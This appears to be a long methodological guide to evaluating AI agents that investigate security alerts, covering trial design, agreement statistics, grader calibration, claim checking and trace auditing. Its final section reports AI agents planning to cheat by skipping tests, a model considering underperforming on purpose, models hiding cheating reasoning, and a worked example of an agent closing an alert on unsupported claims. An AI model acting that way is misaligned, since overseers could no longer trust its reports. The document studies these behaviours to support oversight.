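Bono's main result is that analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. This assumes that a SOC lets the agent close the emails it judges harmless, as it normally does, so that analysts never see them. In the trial, analysts read the whole queue, and Bono then calculated the result as if they had read only the flagged emails and the agent had made no mistakes. He attributes 83 per cent of the gain to the shorter queue. If the agent has 80 per cent precision and recall, and 20 per cent of the emails are malicious, the gain falls to 3.1 times. Over the whole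 queue, analysts who saw the agent's verdicts were only 11 per cent faster than the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.471).

Bono and Xu (2024), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators*, found gains of about 35 per cent in accuracy and 30 per cent in speed, but administrators troubleshooting logins and devices do different work from SOC analysts. All of these trials come from vendors or had vendor support. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* describes Microsoft's first trial as an unblinded self-evaluation without peer review. Independent trials seem to be scarce. *From Hype to ROI*, an economic model from October 2026, still cites figures that match those from Microsoft's first trial as its randomised evidence on analysts' speed.

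### An agent running silently

In a silent run, the agent investigates live alerts and stores its reports where analysts cannot see them. The analysts still work manually, and the test reflects the SOC's real base rate and the usual gaps in its logs. This makes it a good way to test an agent before anyone relies on it.

Information can still leak from the analysts to the agent. If the agent starts after an analyst has commented on the ticket, it may read the answer there. If the analyst has already isolated the computer, the agent may see the traffic stop and conclude that the threat was minor. Results from reputation services also change, so an agent that looks up a domain two days later may find more detections than the analyst did. The agent should therefore start when the alert arrives, without access to analysts' notes, and the team should record when each query ran.

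Even a clean silent run measures only whether the agent agrees with analysts, who can make mistakes. It also cannot show how much time the agent would save analysts, because they never use its reports.

*Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) describes a related design. During a live university contest, researchers gave AI agents the same security puzzles as the human competitors and kept a separate scoreboard for the agents. The puzzles were new, so the agents could not have seen solutions during training. But the 41 people in the study had an AI assistant, so their scores cannot serve as a manual baseline.

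Comparing organisations that adopt a tool with those that do not is easier to arrange but gives weaker evidence. *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity* (2024), a Microsoft study, reports that organisations using Copilot resolved incidents 30 per cent faster in the third month, relative to a control group. That result was only just statistically significant (p = 0.0487), and the results for the first two months were not significant. Organisations that choose to adopt a new tool may also be improving their SOCs in other ways.

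### Choosing and scoring the cases

A random sample of alerts represents everyday work well but contains almost no attacks. At a base rate of 0.1 per cent, 500 random alerts have only about a 40 per cent chance of including even one attack. A team can use the random sample to estimate the rejection rate, and add staged attacks or known past incidents to estimate the detection rate. It should report the two rates separately because the combined sample no longer reflects the real base rate.

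Letting analysts choose the cases introduces another bias. In the South Florida field study, analysts decided which tickets to give the Companion, and Banstola and colleagues warn that the 108 tickets are not a random sample of the queue. Analysts may have chosen alerts they expected the Companion to handle well. A team that selects cases by hand should do so before anyone has seen the agent's results.

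Analysts will usually know whether they are using an agent, but this can be hidden from the people who score the reports. Someone can remove the names and rewrite each report in a common format, with a verdict, a list of claims and the evidence for each. This is worth doing because AI reports often have a recognisable style, and a scorer who likes or distrusts AI may mark them differently.

Evaluators should write the rubric, the list of points that scorers look for, before the trial starts. The Cloud Security Alliance used seven criteria based on experts' ideal answers and gave no partial credit. Scoring without partial credit is easier to reproduce, but it treats an almost complete step the same as a missing one. The rubric should also deduct marks for false or unsupported claims, because otherwise a long report can outscore an accurate one.

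In Microsoft's first trial, experts listed 15 key facts about the incident, and a language model counted how many each participant's summary contained. Edelman and colleagues did not ask the model to look for ungrounded claims, so a summary could include invented details without losing marks. Participants could also paste in Copilot's summary. Novices in this trial included more of the facts than professionals did in the second trial, both with Copilot (10.6 against 7.0) and without it (5.9 against 4.7). The team graded the two trials separately, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the score did not measure expertise.

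Timing should include the time lost to mistakes. In the model from *From Hype to ROI*, an analyst who discovers a wrong answer only at the end has to redo the task by hand, so the total includes both attempts. If a ticket takes 10 minutes by hand and 7.5 with AI, having to redo one ticket in four raises the average with AI to 7.5 + 0.25 × 10 = 10 minutes, the same as working by hand.

When two scorers disagree about a case, they can discuss it or pass it to a third reader. The engineers who labelled *SIR-Bench* disagreed on about 8 per cent of cases and resolved them through discussion. Discussion is quick, but it can favour the more senior or confident scorer. A third reader is less open to that pressure if they see both arguments and the raw evidence, but not who made which argument. The third reader should also check some cases on which the scorers agreed, because two people can miss the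 same thing. If the evidence does not settle a case, the team should label it uncertain rather than force a verdict.

### Agreement beyond chance

Two readers can agree often just because they give the same verdict to most alerts. Cohen's kappa (κ) adjusts for this by comparing their agreement with what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as chance predicts. About 60 per cent of the cases in *SIR-Bench* are attacks. Suppose two readers each call 60 per cent of cases malicious but choose them at random. Both will answer "malicious" on 0.6 × 0.6 = 36 per cent of cases and "benign" on 0.4 × 0.4 = 16 per cent, so they will agree on 52 per cent by chance. The engineers agreed on 94.2 per cent, which gives κ = (0.942 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.88. The published value is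 slightly lower, at 0.87, probably because the engineers' verdicts did not split exactly 60 to 40.

This is strong agreement, but the readings may not have been independent. One engineer labelled each case and another reviewed it, and a reviewer who can see the existing label is more likely to accept it.

Adjusting for chance agreement matters more when attacks are rare. Suppose two analysts read the same 1,000 alerts and each marks 10 as malicious, but both mark only five of the same alerts. They agree on 990 alerts, or 99 per cent, but chance alone would produce 98 per cent agreement, so kappa is only 0.49.

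Kappa also works with more than two verdict categories. In the field study by Banstola and colleagues, the Companion drafted 38 benign, 40 uncertain and 30 malicious verdicts, and the published breakdown implies that analysts filed 71 benign, 13 uncertain and 24 malicious. Chance would produce 34 per cent agreement, so the observed 67 per cent gives a kappa of about 0.50. Kappa does not show who was right in any of these examples.

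### Calibrating an automated grader

People cannot score thousands of reports by hand, so researchers often leave the grading to software or another language model. An automated grader also makes mistakes, and they do not average out as the number of reports grows. For example, a grader that accepts vague claims will make every agent look better. To find out how often the grader is wrong, a team needs people to label a sample of the same reports without seeing the grader's answers.

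For *SIR-Bench*, the AWS team tried using a language model to judge whether a report contained an expected finding, but human annotators often disagreed with it. The team preferred ROUGE-L, which compares wording, partly because it always gives the same answer for the same text. They treat the 94.2 per cent agreement between their analysts as the upper limit for any automated grader, and ROUGE-L comes close at 91.3 per cent. If they measured the 91.3 per cent figure on the same labels they used to choose the threshold, it is probably slightly too high. Teams should set aside some human labels for a final test, and repeat the test whenever the grader or the agent changes.

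Overall agreement is not enough to correct a grader's results, because the two kinds of mistake have opposite effects. Suppose a grader looks for reports that contain a factual error. Its sensitivity is the share of faulty reports that it flags, and its specificity is the share of sound reports that it passes. If the true share of faulty reports is p, the share that the grader flags is:

observed = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

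The last part of the sum consists of sound reports that the grader flagged by mistake. Solving for p gives the corrected rate:

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For example, suppose the grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.8, and flags 30 per cent of reports as faulty. The corrected rate is (0.3 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.1 / 0.7, or about 14 per cent, which is less than half the uncorrected rate. Out of 1,000 reports, about 143 are faulty. The grader flags about 129 of these and about 171 of the 857 sound reports, for a total of 300.

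The human sample has to be large enough to support the correction. If people labelled 100 reports as sound and the grader passed 80 of them, its true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.72 to 0.88. The corrected rate would then lie between 3 and 23 per cent, even if the other two numbers were exact. The team should also draw the sample at random from the reports it wants to measure, since a grader that works well on phishing reports may do worse on malware. If the formula gives a negative rate, at least one of the three inputs is wrong, or the sample was too small.

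## How are the claims in an AI report checked against the evidence?

An agent's average accuracy does not tell an analyst which sentences to believe in a particular report. To find out, the analyst has to take the report apart and compare each claim with the records behind it:

1. Split the report into single claims, each of which can be right or wrong by itself.
2. Mark each claim as an observation (something the organisation's own logs recorded), an outside fact (something from elsewhere, such as a reputation service) or an inference (a conclusion the agent drew).
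3. Find the record or records that support the claim.
4. Rerun the query and read all the results, including rows the agent did not quote.
5. Check the time zone, the time window and the scope, which is the set of machines, accounts and logs that the query covered.
6. Look up each address, domain, file and account at its source, in case the agent copied it wrongly or made it up.
7. Think of the most plausible harmless explanation, and look for evidence that would separate it from the malicious one.

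In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) split six AI-written reports on the contents of two phones into 612 claims. They divided a compound sentence only if each part kept its meaning and context. They labelled each claim as supported, unsupported, contradicted, overstated or incomplete, or excluded it if it stated no fact. An unsupported claim may still prove true if more evidence turns up. A contradicted claim suggests that the AI misread a record, and other claims may depend on the same misreading.

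Even trained people apply these labels differently. The researchers' first and second readings agreed on 494 of the 612 claims, or 81 per cent. They settled the other 118 by going back to the evidence, and did not see the competing labels until they had recorded a decision.

The evidence needed to support a claim depends on the kind of claim. Rerunning a query can confirm an observation, but an inference also needs evidence against other explanations. For example, a Windows log entry for a new scheduled task shows that someone created the task, but not that it ran. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives this example from a benchmark in which agents investigate reconstructed intrusions and cite log records for each finding. With full logs, about 70 per cent of the attackers' actions take at least two records to establish. One record may link a new file to a process number,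 and a second is needed to link that number to a program.

### The command-and-control ticket

A command-and-control server is a machine an attacker uses to send instructions to malware. The university agent's report on rt-guard.com, a suspected command-and-control server, is a good test of the procedure because Banstola and colleagues published the alert, an excerpt from each tool result and the agent's conclusions.

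| Claim | Kind | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A campus machine contacted 100.25.116.109 on 19 November | Observation | Stands |
| It used TLS, the encryption behind secure websites | Observation | Rests on the alert alone |
| The machine was a particular Windows device | Observation | Stands for one connection |
| 17 of 95 engines flagged the domain | Outside fact | Stands |
| The domain is a "confirmed" control server | Inference | Too strong |
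| Repeated sessions indicate malicious beaconing | Inference | Unsettled |
| The machine is probably compromised | Inference | Unsettled |

The alert was for TLS traffic on port 443, but the first row from Splunk, one of the SOC's log stores, has port 80, which normally carries unencrypted web traffic. This may be harmless, since a program can use both ports, and a later row from Microsoft Sentinel has port 443. The Sentinel row records only TCP, the protocol that TLS runs over, so the alert is the only evidence of TLS. The port 80 row is worth checking because the Splunk results include a payload column, and if the request was unencrypted, an analyst may be able to read it there.

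Neither row contains the name rt-guard.com. One address can host many domains, and none of the 95 engines flagged this address. To show that the machine was looking for this domain, a reviewer would need the machine's DNS lookup (the request that turns a name into an address) or the server name sent at the start of the TLS session.

The times of the alert and the address lease have to match before the device can be identified. The alert first fired at 19:22:11 UTC, and the lease was recorded at 14:23:35 Eastern Standard Time (EST). EST is five hours behind UTC, so the lease time is 19:23:35 UTC, which fits the alert. A reviewer who overlooked the label "EST" might reject a correct identification or search for the wrong lease.

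The match is better for some connections than for others. The Sentinel row links the campus's outside address to the internal one at 19:25:54, a little over two minutes after the lease record, assuming that Sentinel was using UTC. But the port 80 connection happened 20 seconds before the lease record and used a different source port. The same device already had the internal address if the lease was a renewal, but another device may have had it if the lease was new. Several machines may also share the outside address, and only the Sentinel row links a connection to this one. The full lease history and the matching Sentinel row for port 80 would probably show whether the same device made that connection.

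"Confirmed" is too strong because the detection count is low and the backdoor's name, which came from the alert's signature, does not appear in the published VirusTotal excerpt. The signature and some of the engines' detections may also be based on the same threat report, which would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. An accurate sentence would give the number of detections and say that the signature links the domain to the backdoor.

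Beaconing is regular contact between malware and its server. The published figure shows only one row from each log source, so a reader cannot tell how many sessions there were or how far apart they were. A reviewer with access to the logs can rerun the queries and measure the gaps. In one case in *APTInvestBench*, the scoring rule for recurring traffic required three connections, with the longer gap at most twice the shorter. An agent cited three connections with gaps of about 149 and 36 minutes. These failed the test, although the agent's queries had returned three others with gaps of 74 and 59 minutes. In another report, an agent claimed a ten-minute interval based on two connections 75 minutes apart. Even regular traffic can be harmless, since many programs check for updates on a schedule.

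The agent had no evidence from the machine itself that it was compromised. None of its five tool calls covered the programs running on the device. One harmless explanation is that somebody followed a link or loaded an advertisement from the site. The record of which program opened the connection would help distinguish this from an infection. The harmless explanation would be more likely if it was a browser in use at the time, and the backdoor more likely if it was an unfamiliar program that starts at every login. Contact that continued while nobody was using the machine would also be suspicious.

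The recommendations need their own check. The system prompt that Banstola and colleagues published includes an instruction to recommend blocking the outside address, and any domain, whenever the agent's verdict is "malicious". The agent's advice to block the address may therefore reflect this instruction more than the evidence. If harmless websites share the address, blocking it would block them too.

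### The SQL-injection ticket

On another ticket at the university, one request in the logs overturned the agent's verdict on a possible SQL injection, an attack that hides database commands in the input to a website. The alert flagged a possible attack disguised with REVERSE, a database function that turns text backwards, in traffic from an outside address to one of the organisation's web servers. The agent treated the signature match and the VirusTotal detections as strong evidence, returned a verdict of malicious, and advised isolating the host and blocking the outside address.

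An analyst then told the agent to check the actual traffic. The request was for a PNG image with "Reverse(1)" in its file name, and its query parameters and body showed no sign of SQL injection. The traffic also looked like it came from an automated crawler, a program that collects web pages. The agent changed its verdict to a likely false positive and adjusted its recommendations.

The agent's original evidence contained little information about the request. The signature seems to have matched a word in a file name, and a reputation score is based on others' past reports about an address. If the SOC had followed the first report, it might have isolated a web server because of a request for an image.

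The published system prompt already included instructions to inspect web payloads, avoid over-relying on VirusTotal and question whether signatures match the traffic. The agent may have been running a different version, since under the published prompt a human does some of the lookups that the agent did itself on the rt-guard.com ticket. Either way, a reviewer should look for the payload in the tool results rather than assume that the agent followed its instructions. The agent's change of verdict is weaker evidence than the request itself, because a model may change its answer when an analyst seems doubtful.

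Suspicious-looking names mislead other models too. Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, gave five models system logs from 51 attack and harmless scenarios. At least four of the models raised the same 19 false alarms, and in 18 of these, many of the models' explanations relied heavily on names. In one, a scheduled task called "clear_logs" ran a script whose name suggested it deleted security records. Gemini 2.5 Pro called the task's name "the most damning evidence". A reviewer would need to read the script and find out who installed it, since routine maintenance also deletes old logs. The researchers consider four of the 19 cases hard to judge without outside context, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

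### When the agent found nothing

"No evidence found" can mean that nothing happened, that the SOC did not log the activity, that the records had expired, or that the query was wrong. All four produce the same empty result, so even if the trace confirms that the agent ran the query, the reviewer still has to establish that the query could have found the activity.

Wang and colleagues measured what share of the attackers' actions in *APTInvestBench* could be established from different sets of logs. The share was 97 per cent with every log source, 85 per cent with only the logs from the computers themselves, and 37 per cent with only network logs. With every source but only four to eight hours of history, it was 65 per cent. An agent with only network logs could therefore run every query correctly and still find no evidence of most of the attack.

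One agent in the benchmark, running GPT-5.6 Sol, handled missing evidence well. It had only network logs, and its queries for two of its three alerts returned no records. It had been instructed that an empty result does not prove a false positive, and it did not infer from the missing records what had happened on the computers. It later found no further transfers to the attacker's domain, but still listed data theft as an open hypothesis. Another agent queried a web log that was missing from its environment. It never retrieved the records that identified the program behind a malicious file, although another log contained them.

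A reviewer can test an empty result in four steps. First, the reviewer confirms that the log covers the machine and the period. Second, they check the field names, the time zone and whether the tool returned only the first page of results. Third, they run the same query for something that should be there, such as a known login on that machine in the same period. If that also returns nothing, the query or the log is at fault. Finally, they rewrite the claim to match the search. For example, "no persistence found" could refer to almost any search, so they replace it with a claim a colleague can check, such as "No new scheduled tasks on this laptop between 10:00 and 11:00".

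The same caution applies to reputation services. An address that no engine flags may be harmless, or too new for anyone to have reported it.

This check matters most for benign verdicts because they often leave little else to examine. Anand and colleagues analysed false alarms in detail but found missed attacks difficult to study, since a model that labels everything benign often reports no suspicious activity. The reviewer then has to look for what is missing from the list of searches.

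### How often do citations hold up?

A citation saves the reviewer a search only if it leads to the right record. For one phone, Das and colleagues defined 27 facts that a report should contain, and the reports from all three models contained all 27. However, the share of required citations that were valid was 89 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 77 per cent for Qwen3-235B, and zero for Llama 3.1 8B. The evidence still supported 85 of Llama's 142 claims, so a claim with an invalid citation is not necessarily false. The citation may give the wrong identifier for a real record or refer to evidence that does not exist, and the reviewer has to find out which.

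Across the three reports on that phone, 125 of 547 claims (23 per cent) had no support in the evidence. These figures may not apply to other systems, because the study covers only six reports and does not include the strongest current models, and its authors did all the labelling.

Agents also fail to cite evidence they have already found. Across the 11 models in *APTInvestBench*, queries returned enough evidence for 44 per cent of the attack actions that the logs could establish, but the citations in the reports supported only 25 per cent. For one agent, the researchers examined 38 actions for which it had retrieved enough evidence but cited too little. For at least 25 of these, the saved tool output contained the complete evidence. Searching the trace is therefore worthwhile before deleting a claim that lacks a sufficient citation.

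The models vary widely around this average. In the cases that Wang and colleagues used to compare confidence ratings, GPT-6 Astra cited no unrelated background records, while each of the other ten models cited between 30 and 250. The main score measures only whether the cited records are sufficient to establish the action, so a relevant citation does not guarantee that the model interpreted the records correctly.

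Some published figures are better, but they come from favourable or poorly documented conditions. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on investigations using public sources, found only one system with a measured hallucination rate. That system had 96 per cent citation accuracy and a 4 per cent hallucination rate on a private, curated collection of documents. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, cites a hallucination rate of 0.1 per cent over 1,000 alerts for the Cognitive SOC system, but the rate alone does not show how strictly anyone checked the claims.

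Software can do some of the matching. *DeepFaith* (Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert, 2026) describes a system that splits a report into claims, compares them with structured evidence and regenerates the report if too few match. In the researchers' own test network, the full system reduced the share of unsupported claims from 32 to 8 per cent. But much of the structured evidence comes from another AI system, including an estimate of the attack's stage. If that estimate is wrong, a report can match it perfectly and still be wrong.

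### Asking the model whether it is sure

A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 80 per cent of the answers it gives with 80 per cent confidence are correct. *From Unreliable to Usable* (Qian, 2026) tested this on published reports about 354 attack campaigns. Two low-cost models listed the groups, vulnerabilities and techniques involved in each campaign. Their average stated confidence was 80 to more than 90 per cent, but only 5 to 32 per cent of their answers were correct. A flagship model was also badly calibrated.

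The scoring somewhat understated the models' accuracy. Qian estimates that about 20 per cent of the answers marked wrong were relevant to the attack but missing from the answer key. About 66 per cent were items that the source mentioned only as background but the models reported as part of the attack, and 1 per cent had no basis in the text. These percentages are approximate because language models did the labelling in this single-author preprint.

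Qian then added a single sentence to the source text that falsely linked something to the attack. In 45 such tests, this changed between 95.6 and 100 per cent of the models' high-confidence judgements. Asking the same model or a separate one to verify the answer did not solve the problem. A model that rereads the same misleading text has no new evidence to correct itself with. On the SQL-injection ticket, by contrast, the analyst's question helped because it led the agent to a record it had not properly examined.

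Confidence can still help a reviewer decide what to check first. Qian ran each extraction five times and ranked the answers by how often they recurred. For one model's list of attack groups, 50 per cent of the top-ranked answers were correct, compared with 32 per cent overall.

Deleting claims below a fixed confidence level is riskier. When Wang and colleagues removed every claim with a stated confidence below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra's reports kept 99 per cent of the attack actions that their citations had supported, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's kept only 46 per cent.

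Agreement between tools can mislead in a similar way. Zhang (2026), in *When AI Investigators Cannot Trust Their Tools*, gave small open models the verdicts of four network attack detectors and falsified some of those verdicts. With all four detectors working normally, the models judged at least 97 per cent of connections correctly. When three detectors gave the same false answer, accuracy fell to 13 per cent or less. Zhang then added a check that compared disputed connections with known examples, using raw traffic data that the falsified detectors could not alter. With this check, the models were right in 84 to 88 per cent of cases, even when three detectors were falsified. But when Zhang introduced errors into the reference data, those errors carried over into the models' verdicts.

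## How are an agent's tool calls audited?

An agent can skip an important search or disable someone's account and still produce a report in which every claim matches the evidence. The report may mention neither, so a reviewer has to audit the trace to find out.

Scores for final answers hide the same kind of difference. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compare two coding agents that get the same failing score, even though one made a minor syntax error and the other deleted an entire branch of a project's code.

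### What a usable trace records

The trace should record the run's instructions, model version and prompt version, and the account the agent used, with its permissions. For each tool call, it should record the tool's name, the full arguments, the raw result, any error and the time.

Without these details, a reviewer has to guess what happened. The full arguments show whether the agent queried FIN-22 or FIN-12. The account's permissions can explain an empty result, since some systems return no rows instead of an error when an account lacks access to a log. A recorded prompt version would have shown whether the university's agent was running the published prompt when it misjudged the SQL-injection ticket.

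The trace should include the raw result because a model's summary can leave out rows or add facts that aren't in the result. The software around the model may also shorten a long result before the model reads it, so the trace should keep both the full and shortened versions. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes a coding agent that fails to fix a bug because it never receives all the error messages.

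Ezell and colleagues also recommend keeping random seeds and other settings, tool versions, and a history of changes to the agent's software, so that investigators can rerun an incident. The model's provider may not keep inputs and outputs for long. According to the paper, Anthropic stored them for 30 days by default, and approved customers could arrange for it to store nothing. A SOC that discovers an intrusion months later will need its own copy of the traces, and should restrict access to them because they can contain passwords and personal data.

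### The OpenTelemetry conventions

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project that standardises how software records its own operation, is developing a common format for these traces. Its semantic conventions for generative AI name the fields and each kind of step. The basic unit is a span, a timed record of one operation. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* demonstrates the format with a coding assistant. One span covers the agent's whole run and contains smaller spans for each model call and tool call.

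By default, the assistant's trace leaves out prompts and tool arguments because they may contain sensitive data. It includes only details such as the model's name, the amount of text processed and the time taken. A reviewer could see that an agent ran a log query, but not which machine it searched for. A SOC therefore has to turn on content capture before the first run it wants to audit.

The table compares the items a reviewer needs with the fields in two OpenTelemetry documents, *Gen AI* (the official list) and *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*.

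| Item | OpenTelemetry field | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | `gen_ai.system_instructions`, `gen_ai.input.messages` | Optional, and software may shorten them |
| Tool name | `gen_ai.tool.name` | Does not show what the agent searched for |
| Full arguments | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | May contain sensitive data |
| Raw result | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Covers successful calls only |
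| Error | `error.type` | Required only when an operation fails |
| Time | Start and end of the span | Clocks can differ between systems |
| Model version | `gen_ai.request.model`, `gen_ai.response.model` | The model requested may differ from the one that answered |
| Prompt version | None | `gen_ai.prompt.name` gives only a name |
| Identity and permissions | None for the person or the permissions | `gen_ai.agent.id` and `gen_ai.agent.version` identify the software |

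The last row shows the most serious gap for a SOC. TinyFish's *The OTel GenAI spec has an implicit reader*, a company newsletter, argues that the conventions suit a developer tracing a fault to a particular build. An auditor also needs to know who authorised the agent to act, under what constraints, and whether those constraints held. Until the conventions cover this, a team can add its own fields for the account, its permissions and the person who approved the run.

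The conventions are also unfinished. OpenTelemetry lists their status as "Development", and *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026) reports that they moved to a separate repository in June 2026 and had no official release there by 21 August. Field names may still change, so a team should record which version its traces follow.

In November, OpenTelemetry's *Building an Agent Harness for OTel Instrumentation with GenAI Semantic Conventions* (2026) described a trial in which AI agents write the code that produces traces. Engineers review the code, and a program called Weaver checks the traces. This kind of check can confirm that a trace is correctly formatted, but the trace may still omit a call.

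### The audit, in order

Suppose a low-severity alert flags an unfamiliar program, pdfmerge.exe, that started on the laptop HR-07 at 09:12 UTC. An agent takes the case half an hour later and makes four calls:

| Call | Time (UTC) | Tool and arguments | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:42:05 | Search programs started on HR-07, 09:00 to 09:42 | 6 rows, including pdfmerge.exe at 09:12, run from the Downloads folder |
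| 2 | 09:42:11 | Look up the file's hash on a reputation service | 0 of 70 engines flag it |
| 3 | 09:42:16 | Search network connections from HR-07, 09:00 to 09:42 | Error: timed out after 30 seconds |
| 4 | 09:42:52 | Set the alert's status to "closed, benign" | Done |

The agent concludes that pdfmerge.exe is benign. It reports that an employee ran the file from the Downloads folder, that no antivirus engine flags it, that the program made no outside connections, and that a search of all company laptops found no other copies.

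A reviewer can audit this trace in six steps:

1. Match each claim in the report to a call. Calls 1 and 2 support the first two claims.
2. Look for calls that the report mentions but the trace lacks. The agent never searched the other laptops, since its only search for programs was limited to HR-07.
3. Look for failed, empty or shortened results that the agent read as "nothing there". Call 3 timed out, so the agent does not know whether the program made any connections.
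4. Check the scope of each query, including the machine, the log and the time window. Both searches name the right laptop and cover the half-hour after the program started.
5. List the obvious steps that the agent omitted. Here, it should have retried the network search and searched the other laptops.
6. List every action that changed a system, and find out whether anyone authorised it. Call 4 closed the alert. If the SOC's rules let the agent close low-severity alerts, it had permission, but the reviewer should still reopen this one because two of the four claims behind the verdict have no support.

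The timeout is easy to miss. The OpenTelemetry result field covers only successful calls, so a viewer that displays results but not errors might show a blank for call 3, much as it would for a search that found nothing. Shortened results can also mislead. If a tool returns only the first 100 of 4,000 rows, an agent may report that an address "does not appear" when it is in row 2,300.

Agents often have problems with tools. Kirgis and colleagues cite benchmarks in which tool errors account for more than half of failed tasks. Those benchmarks cover other kinds of work, so the share in a SOC may differ.

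### Auditing more traces than people can read

Ordinary software can do part of the audit by listing every failed call and every call to a tool that changes a system, which requires no judgement about what the agent meant. Deciding whether the agent misread a result is harder, and teams often give that task to a second language model.

Kirgis and colleagues recommend starting with a broad question, reading example traces, and narrowing the question into a written rule. For instance, "Did the agent misread its results?" might become "Does the report deny any activity that the agent searched for only with a failed query?" The team then checks the grading model's answers against human labels, as with any automated grader. The model also needs the full trace, because it cannot detect that an agent broke an instruction if the instruction is missing.

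The purpose of the audit determines how accurate the model must be. To catch a rare and dangerous action, such as deleting a database, the team should accept some false alarms to avoid missing a case, because a person can quickly check the few traces that the model flags. Estimating how often agents misread results requires more care, since missed cases and false alarms both distort the estimate. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) also starts by defining a purpose. In its worked example, the researchers read logs from 40 hacking challenges to check that the test had worked as intended.

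A model grading traces could make mistakes like the agent's, but Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently over thousands of steps. Reading long traces may take a lot of work, but they expect a close reading of a few to be more informative than additional test runs. This is plausible for narrow rules like the one about failed queries.

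### Scoring the path and the outcome

An outcome score measures whether the agent's final answer was right, while a path score measures how the agent worked, including which tools it chose and how it used them.

*SIR-Bench* has a simple path score called tool coverage, the share of the tools expected for each type of attack that the agent used. AWS's agent scored 100 per cent. In every investigation, it used CloudTrail, listed the account's servers and permissions, and checked Cost Explorer, which shows the account's spending. Yet its reports left out more than half of the novel findings.

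These results are consistent because a call to CloudTrail counts towards coverage whether or not the query was useful. The AWS team treats the score as optional, since strong models nearly always use the expected tools, but considers it useful for checking that a weaker model can run its tools at all. Engineers tagged each novel finding with the tool and type of request needed to reach it, so a reviewer could also check whether the agent missed a finding because it never made the call or because it failed to use the result.

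Elastic, which sells security software that includes such agents, grades the steps an agent takes together with the outcome. Its engineers set up a simulated intrusion on a Windows server and give more than two dozen models the same 21 requests. Each model runs in the same agent, with the same tools and data. The requests cover seven kinds of work, including judging alerts, hunting for threats and writing detection rules, and range from clear to deliberately ambiguous. Software records every tool call and removes the models' names, then a person or a language model grades each trace from 1 to 10.

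Some checks have fixed answers. The supposed malware in the scenario has the hash of the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus engines flag by design. A lookup on VirusTotal therefore always returns a malicious verdict, and Elastic's engineers don't have to handle real malware. In one published trace, 65 engines flagged the file and 3 did not. A model that calls the file clean, or never looks it up, is wrong. When a model writes an automated workflow, Elastic's software runs it on a live system to see whether it works.

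The EICAR hash is well known, which may complicate the test. A model could remember it from training and answer "malicious" without a lookup, which would be visible in the trace. It could also recognise the file and correctly call it harmless, but that answer would count as wrong under the answer key.

If a task requires a tool call and the model answers without making it, Elastic caps the score at 6 out of 10, even if the answer is plausible. That cap is still generous, because an analyst who receives such an answer has to do the lookup by hand. Elastic also found that model rankings changed with the kind of work, so a model that is good at open-ended hunting may be mediocre at a response that requires several steps in order. Since Elastic built both the agent and the test, these rankings may not carry over to a buyer with different tools.

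A path score can be too strict if it compares the agent's calls with a single reference sequence. On the rt-guard.com ticket, the agent checked VirusTotal before it identified the machine's owner, but the reverse order would have worked as well. Elastic's graders look for the right tools "in a reasonable order" rather than an exact match. A test can list the facts the agent must establish and accept any sound sequence of calls that establishes them. It should require a particular order only where order affects safety, such as confirming a threat before isolating a computer.

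Kirgis and colleagues argue against ignoring the path altogether, as some people would because a right answer is useful however the agent got it. They say that a test is supposed to predict how an agent will behave elsewhere, and that a success reached by a shortcut may not survive a small change in conditions. For example, the agent that searched FIN-12 instead of FIN-22 reached the right verdict only because the wrong laptop happened to have failed logins. Without those failed logins, the same mistake would have produced a benign verdict.

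Their study of τ-Bench Airline, a simulated customer-service test, shows that outcome scores can miss large differences in how agents behave. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in on 13 tasks in which simulated customers pressed for exceptions to the airline's policy.

The traces also exposed errors or ambiguities in 25 of the test's 50 tasks, some of them in the answer key. When the researchers excluded these tasks, the average share that a model completed in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 per cent, which means that the share for the excluded tasks was only about 1.6 per cent. The researchers had begun by looking for tasks that nearly every model failed, and removing such tasks raises the average whether they are faulty or just difficult. The result therefore depends on the researchers' manual check of each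 task. A SOC that tests its own agent should also manually check cases that every good model fails, since the answer key may be wrong.

### Stated reasoning is another claim

Many traces also contain the model's chain of thought, text in which it works through the task before acting. This can reveal things that the answer does not. Ezell and colleagues describe a 2025 evaluation in which an OpenAI agent's chain of thought contained a plan to cheat by skipping tests of its code. Kirgis and colleagues cite another 2025 case, in which OpenAI's o3 considered doing badly on purpose in a test of its abilities but then answered honestly, so the answer alone gave no sign that it had considered this.

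However, Ezell and colleagues warn, citing research from 2023, that a model's chain of thought does not always reflect the process that produced its answer. They also cite a 2025 finding that penalising models for reasoning about cheating can lead them to hide the behaviour. A chain of thought with nothing suspicious in it is therefore weak evidence that nothing went wrong.

Elastic's engineers found that some models wrote an excellent plan for an investigation and then did not carry it out, while others made the right calls with little commentary. If the chain of thought contains "I checked the login history", the reviewer should look for the query and its result, just as they would for a sentence in the report. If the reviewer asks the agent why it closed an alert, the answer is another claim to check, because the model writes it after the event.

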